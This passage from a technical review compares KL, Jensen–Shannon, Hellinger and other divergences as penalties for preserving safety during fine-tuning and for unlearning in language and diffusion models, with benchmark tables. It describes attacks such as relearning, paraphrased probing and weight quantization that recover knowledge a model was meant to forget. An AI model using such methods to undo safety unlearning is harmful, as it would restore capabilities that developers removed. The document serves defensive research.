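an expansion that *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies to its own training. F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the answers to the chosen prompts depend on the weights. A change that leaves those answers as they were incurs almost no penalty, whatever it does to answers elsewhere.

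Smooth f-divergences agree near the reference up to a scale factor, so replacing KL with χ² or Jensen–Shannon only multiplies this expression by a constant, which β can offset. Changing the prompts changes F itself, and therefore which kinds of drift the penalty restrains.

In a practical example from the same paper, models trained under a guardrail, a prompt with safety instructions, and the KL penalty applied only under that prompt. By Pinsker's inequality, an expected KL of 0.02 limits the change in the rate of unsafe answers to √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points, when the guardrail is present. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary chat without the guardrail.

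Yet protection can extend beyond the chosen prompts. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty only to narrow, harmful training examples, and it still removed most of the misalignment on general questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their experiments, narrow fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions for training and test prompts, and the shifts were more similar when the activations had overlapped more before training.

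*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) finds a direction in the activations that is associated with safety, then penalizes movement along it, using only reasoning examples. The paper makes the stronger claim that the protection must extend to harmful prompts because the same weight change applies to every input. But one weight change can affect different inputs in different ways, so a shared weight change doesn't by itself guarantee protection. The protection depends on how similarly the model represents harmful prompts and the reasoning examples.

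A more direct approach is to compute the penalty on prompts where developers want to preserve behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods of preventing unwanted generalization with a limited amount of alignment data. A simple KL penalty on that data did better than more sophisticated methods, and mixing the data into the training set was not enough. Mixing teaches the model the particular answers in the data, whereas the penalty keeps its whole distribution over possible answers close to the reference's. Azarbal and colleagues still found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment.

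Their results seem to conflict with those of Kaczér and colleagues, who recommend adding data over using a KL penalty. But Kaczér's group placed the penalty on the examples the model was supposed to learn from, where it directly opposed the fit term. A penalty on separate alignment prompts opposes learning only to the extent that the two kinds of prompt share the same weights and activations. DPH-RL separated its prompts similarly, and there too the clearest gains were on tasks outside the training data. The two safety studies differ in other ways, so a proper test would apply the same penalty to both sets of prompts in a single experiment.

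Some tokens in a response matter more for safety than others. Fu and colleagues compared a model with a copy given a safety prompt on 500 harmful requests. The KL between them was highest in the first ten tokens and declined after about the thirtieth. The two differed greatly on words such as "Sure" and "Here" that begin a compliant answer. A penalty averaged evenly over a long response gives those few tokens little weight. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead concentrates its KL penalty on safety-related tokens during fine-tuning, which leaves the model freer to change the rest of its answer.

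## Experiments in unlearning

Unlearning requires a large change on a few inputs and almost none elsewhere. If a model usually reveals a private detail when asked, the unlearned model should hardly ever reveal it, so the density ratio of that answer has to fall close to zero. On the retain set, every ratio should stay near 1. Because smooth divergences differ greatly only when ratios are far from 1, the choice of divergence should matter a great deal in the forget loss but little in the retain loss, unless training damages something it was meant to keep.

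### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent minimizes log π(y), the log-probability of the unwanted answer, which has no lower limit. For a token with probability q, the absolute values of the gradient with respect to the logits sum to 2(1 − q). This sum is 0.2 at q = 0.9 and almost 2 at q = 0.000001, so the gradient is largest after the model has already forgotten the token. Further updates then damage whatever else depends on the same weights.

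Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this failure catastrophic collapse. They measured forgetting on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, using a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. A p-value above 0.05 means the test did not distinguish the two models. With a forget set covering two authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model after six updates and then quickly got worse. With 10 or 20 authors, its p-value never reached 0.05, even with a KL anchor on the retain set.

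Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without the preferred response:

(2/β) log(1 + u^β),

where u is the density ratio of the unwanted answer. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2u^β/(1 + u^β), which starts at 1 and fades as the answer becomes rarer. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.18 when each token of a 50-token answer has become 37% less likely, which makes the whole answer about 10 billion times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

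A simplified model shows how much the fading helps. Suppose each unit of training lowers the answer's log-probability by an amount equal to the weight. After 100 units, gradient ascent has lowered it by 100 and NPO with β = 0.1 by 29. After 10,000 units, gradient ascent has lowered it by 10,000 and NPO by 76. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a logistic classifier, whose distance from its starting point grows linearly under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO.

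On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to exceed 0.05 in forget quality when forgetting 20 authors while preserving most of the model's other abilities. The retain loss, which was ordinary training on correct answers, also improved forgetting as its weight rose from 0 to 2, but a weight of 5 made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss helped by preserving sentence structure, so the model gave fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Forgetting half the authors took a retain weight of 5, and forgetting 90% took a weight of 12.

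They also tracked the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set. It exploded under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. They concluded that a moderate KL is preferable and that earlier work was wrong to maximize it. However, they based this on the training curves of methods that also differ in other ways, not on runs that fixed the KL at different levels. The conclusion still makes sense if the goal is to imitate a retrained model, since that model is only a limited distance from the original.

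### Worst-case evaluation

A single question can miss knowledge that a model still has, so Singh and colleagues ask each forget question in 15 paraphrases, then ask them again after three answered questions from the retain set. A fact counts as forgotten only if every answer is wrong. This is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 5% chance of answering correctly on each of the 30 attempts would fail the test 79% of the time.

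They also replaced ROUGE, a common score that counts shared words in order, with a language model as judge. If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris", ROUGE recall is 0.83 for "The capital of France is Marseille" but only 0.17 for a correct answer in a different word order. Six people checked 360 of the judge's verdicts and almost always agreed with them.

The stricter test changed the results on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people. After training with gradient difference, the model answered 0% of the original questions correctly but 22% in the worst case. For NPO, the figure rose from 24% to 50%, so its success on TOFU did not carry over to this harder test. The original model's score also rose, from 61% to 79%, so part of the increase comes from how much any model's answers vary with the wording. The ranking of methods changed too. Gradient difference had the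 best ROUGE score on the original questions, slightly ahead of JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, but in the worst case JensUn left only 6% of the answers recoverable.

### Jensen–Shannon in both losses

JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence in both the forget loss and the retain loss. It trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea", repeated or cut to the length of the original answer. A KL forget loss with the same target would be ordinary supervised training on that string.

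Singh and colleagues compare the two with a lemma about a single token. If the model gives the target token probability q, the gradients with respect to the logits have total sizes of

- 2(1 − q) for KL;
- q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for Jensen–Shannon.

| Probability of the target token | KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
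| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

At the start of unlearning, the model rarely says "No idea", so KL pulls about 2,000 times as hard as Jensen–Shannon. The retain loss exerts no pull yet, because the model still matches the reference. Singh and colleagues argue that KL's strong early pull causes damage that later training cannot repair, while Jensen–Shannon keeps the two losses in balance.

The Jensen–Shannon response is redescending, so a target token that the model almost never produces has almost no influence. That helps when the extreme point is bad data, but in unlearning the extreme point is what developers want the model to learn.

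The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars. The retain questions covered related topics. The win rate compares the unlearned model's answers to general requests with the original model's, so 0.5 means equal quality. The last two columns give the worst-case score on the forget set after further training on unrelated facts or on the retain set. All figures except the win rates are percentages.

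| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Win rate | After unrelated facts | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60.1 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 46.8 | 0.22 | 51 | 53 |
| NPO | 6 | 44.8 | 0.27 | – | – |
| RMU | 12 | 59.1 | 0.37 | 14 | 24 |
| KL in both losses | 1 | 51.3 | 0.36 | 40 | 51 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 0.48 | 3 | 23 |

JensUn removed everything in the forget set and lost the least general quality, though RMU, which changes the model's internal activations, preserved more of the retain set. After further training on the retain set, the two methods had almost the same score on the forget set, but JensUn's had risen from 0% and RMU's from 12%. Doubling the unlearning to 400 steps cut JensUn's score after this further training from 23% to 3% and hardly changed the other methods' scores.

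JensUn also withstood stronger attacks. After 200 steps of training on the forget questions for two of the five topics, an unlearned model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics. After 1,000 steps, it answered 9. Quantizing the 400-step model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, which can bring back hidden knowledge, recovered nothing. The researchers report no quantization results for the KL version, so this test does not compare the divergences.

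The results on RWKU were more mixed. JensUn had the best balance of forgetting and general quality, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from about 60% to just over 40%. When the number of people to forget rose from 10 to 20, the share of forget questions the model still answered rose from 6% to 17%.

### Whether a distant target still pulls

With the default settings, the weak early pull did not stop JensUn from learning. Its accuracy on the forget set reached zero within about 100 steps.

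The optimizer probably explains this. Singh and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant barely changes the updates, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A tiny forget gradient can move the model at normal speed as long as the retain gradient is zero. This also weakens the explanation that Jensen–Shannon protects the model by making small early changes. A more likely reason is the relative strength of the two losses once the model starts to move.

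If a model has memorized the text, gradient ascent and NPO have a weak pull at the start, because 2(1 − q) is small when q is close to 1. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025), both methods barely left the starting point with gradient descent with momentum, a simpler optimizer than AdamW. Two passes over the data with AdamW were enough to move them away from it.

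Klochkov proposes another remedy, the loss −log(1 − q), whose gradient has a total size of 2q. The gradient is largest when the model gives the unwanted token a probability near 1, and it shrinks toward zero as that probability falls. At q = 0.99, it is about 100 times as large as the gradient used in gradient ascent.

There are signs of the weak pull in JensUn when the anchor is stronger. Singh and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss in longer runs without paraphrased training questions:

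| Retain weight | Forget set | Retain set | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 49.2% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1% | 49.1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2% | 48.8% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 38% | 49.3% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 48% | 50.3% | 0.52 |

Forgetting largely stops working between weights of 2 and 3. A redescending forget loss could produce this jump, because its pull toward "No idea" is weak when that answer is rare, and the anchor keeps it rare. But gradient difference showed a similar jump at a different weight, so other causes are possible.

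The anchor also seems to have done little to protect the retain set. In the table, a tenfold increase in the anchor's weight changed retain-set accuracy by about one point.

None of the main comparisons changes only the retain loss. The version with KL in both losses also used a learning rate less than a third of JensUn's and half the forget weight. JensUn's resistance to relearning may therefore come partly from larger changes to the model's weights, which Jensen–Shannon made tolerable. Both versions gave the retain loss a weight of 0.5, and near the reference KL is four times as strict as Jensen–Shannon at the same weight. The KL version had the stricter anchor but lost more general quality, which suggests that the forget loss caused most of that drop.

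### Other divergences in the forget loss

Developers also use unlearning to stop image models from drawing particular characters, artistic styles or nudity. In *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) train the model to treat a prompt for the unwanted concept like a prompt for a substitute. They call the substitute an "anchor", but it is the target of the forget loss and does not limit drift from a reference.

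Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, usually treat each step as a normal distribution with fixed variance. KL then reduces to the squared error M between the model's output and the target output. Other divergences have the same optimum but multiply the gradient of M by a different weight, which is e^(−M) for Hellinger and e^M for χ². At M = 3, the weights are 0.05 for Hellinger, 1 for KL and 20 for χ², so Hellinger gives almost no weight to the examples furthest from their target.

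In one test, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to forget Grumpy Cat. A classifier still recognized the cat in 70% of images after Hellinger training and 53% after KL training. It recognized Snoopy, which the model was supposed to keep, in 97% of images after Hellinger training and 70% after KL training. These percentages are consistent with only 30 images each, so the difference in preservation is clearer than the difference in forgetting. When the target was Salvador Dalí's style, forgetting was almost equal, and Hellinger training again preserved much more.

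For nudity, Hellinger did better on most tests. On ordinary risky prompts, the rate of nude images was 6% with Hellinger, 12% with KL and 20% with χ². But on one set of adversarial prompts, KL did better, with a rate of 6% against 16% for Hellinger. The poor result for χ² also shows that a stronger pull does not always improve forgetting.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has no simple formula for normal distributions, so Novello and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. When they tested unlearning of Van Gogh's style, 80% of the images from this version were still recognizable imitations, compared with 20% for the version that used the direct Hellinger formula. Such estimates generally gave erratic results, which they attribute to small training batches. The comparison is therefore evidence about the estimation method more than about Jensen–Shannon itself.

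*f-fum* (Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) applies unlearning to federated learning, in which many devices train one model without sharing their data. It maximizes a divergence from the original model on the forget set, which Zhang and colleagues warned against for KL, and alternates this with steps that keep the model close to the original on retained data. The tests used small image classifiers, and each result is an average of three runs.

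No divergence was best in every setting. With five devices, after one with poisoned data was removed, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, was 77.5% with Jensen–Shannon, 77.2% with χ² and 69.6% with KL. With ten devices, the three accuracies were within about a point of each other. When the removed device had clean data, Jensen–Shannon did worst with ten devices, at 63%, compared with 74% for KL and 78% for χ². Two of the three loss components changed together in these comparisons, so they do not isolate the effect of the forget loss.

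Karimian and colleagues caution that a bounded Jensen–Shannon value does not guarantee bounded gradients or stable training. A bounded function can still be very steep, as sin(1000x) is. Singh and colleagues' lemma bounds the gradient with respect to the logits, but one change in the weights can affect many logits at once. We can therefore infer little from the divergence's upper bound of log 2 about how far the weights can move.

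Reverse KL has also done well as a forget loss. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) takes the model's current output, reduces the unwanted token's probability to that of a random guess, and scales up the other tokens' probabilities to compensate. It then trains the model toward this modified output with reverse KL and anchors it to the original model with forward KL. In an ablation on news articles, models trained with reverse KL as the forget loss forgot more than those trained with forward KL, while retaining similar ability.

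The difference in gradients may explain this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the target probability is 0.00001. When the unwanted token has a probability of 90%, the gradient on its logit is 1.2 under reverse KL and 0.9 under forward KL. At 1%, the gradients are 0.07 and 0.01, so reverse KL still pushes the token down when forward KL has almost stopped.

RKLD, an earlier distillation method, also uses reverse KL, but it made the model forget much less than Unilogit did at the same level of retained ability. Using reverse KL therefore does not guarantee that a method works. Vasilev and colleagues attribute part of Unilogit's advantage to calculating the target from the current model instead of the original.

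### Changing only the retain loss

Klochkov comes closest to testing the anchor separately. His experiments combine the loss −log(1 − q) with a penalty on drift, either reverse KL or what he calls quadratic KL, which is the variance of log u under the policy. Quadratic KL is proportional to KL for small drift, though it is not an f-divergence.

Farther from the reference, quadratic KL penalizes new behaviour more than reverse KL does but barely penalizes the loss of old behaviour, which matters for forgetting. If the policy gives 1% probability to a token that the reference gives one in a million, reverse KL is 0.08 and quadratic KL is 0.84. If the policy reduces a token's probability from 10% to one in a million, reverse KL is 0.11 and quadratic KL is only 0.0001.

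Klochkov tested both on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles or the Harry Potter books. The forget and retain scores measure how well the model answers questions about the text in each set, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Text and penalty | Forget set | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 64.2 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| News, reverse KL | 58.2 | 52.7 | 39.0 |
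| News, quadratic KL | 40.0 | 50.8 | 31.0 |
| Books, before unlearning | 59.4 | 66.9 | 26.3 |
| Books, reverse KL | 22.0 | 59.1 | 26.6 |
| Books, quadratic KL | 17.5 | 43.0 | 25.6 |

With quadratic KL, the model forgot more of both what it was supposed to forget and what it was supposed to keep. This agrees with the theory that an anchor that only lightly penalizes dropped responses lets the policy forget. On the news articles, most of the extra damage was in MMLU scores, not on the retain set.

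The comparison has limits. Each result averages only three runs, and each run ended when the model could no longer recite the forgotten text well, so the runs may have differed in length. The reference also moved slowly toward the policy during training, so the penalty limited the speed of drift more than the total drift. As written, quadratic KL is about twice as large as KL near the reference, but a stricter penalty would not explain the greater loss of knowledge.

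Klochkov measured drift on ordinary web text instead of the benchmark's retain set. With this anchor, standard methods lost less retained knowledge than in earlier published results that used the retain set, which again suggests that the choice of text matters. Klochkov's method also leaked less information about which texts the model had trained on than SimNPO, a variant of NPO, and FLAT did in published results. FLAT adjusts the loss using only forget data, so comparisons with it can't show which divergence suits a retain loss.

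Some of the forgetting under quadratic KL was temporary. Klochkov took a model that had unlearned news articles and trained it on general instructions unrelated to them. Its score on the forget set rose from 40 to 58, and its MMLU score recovered from 33 to 41, but its ability to recite the articles word for word stayed low. Unlearning had apparently removed some of the model's ability to answer questions while leaving much of the knowledge in its weights.
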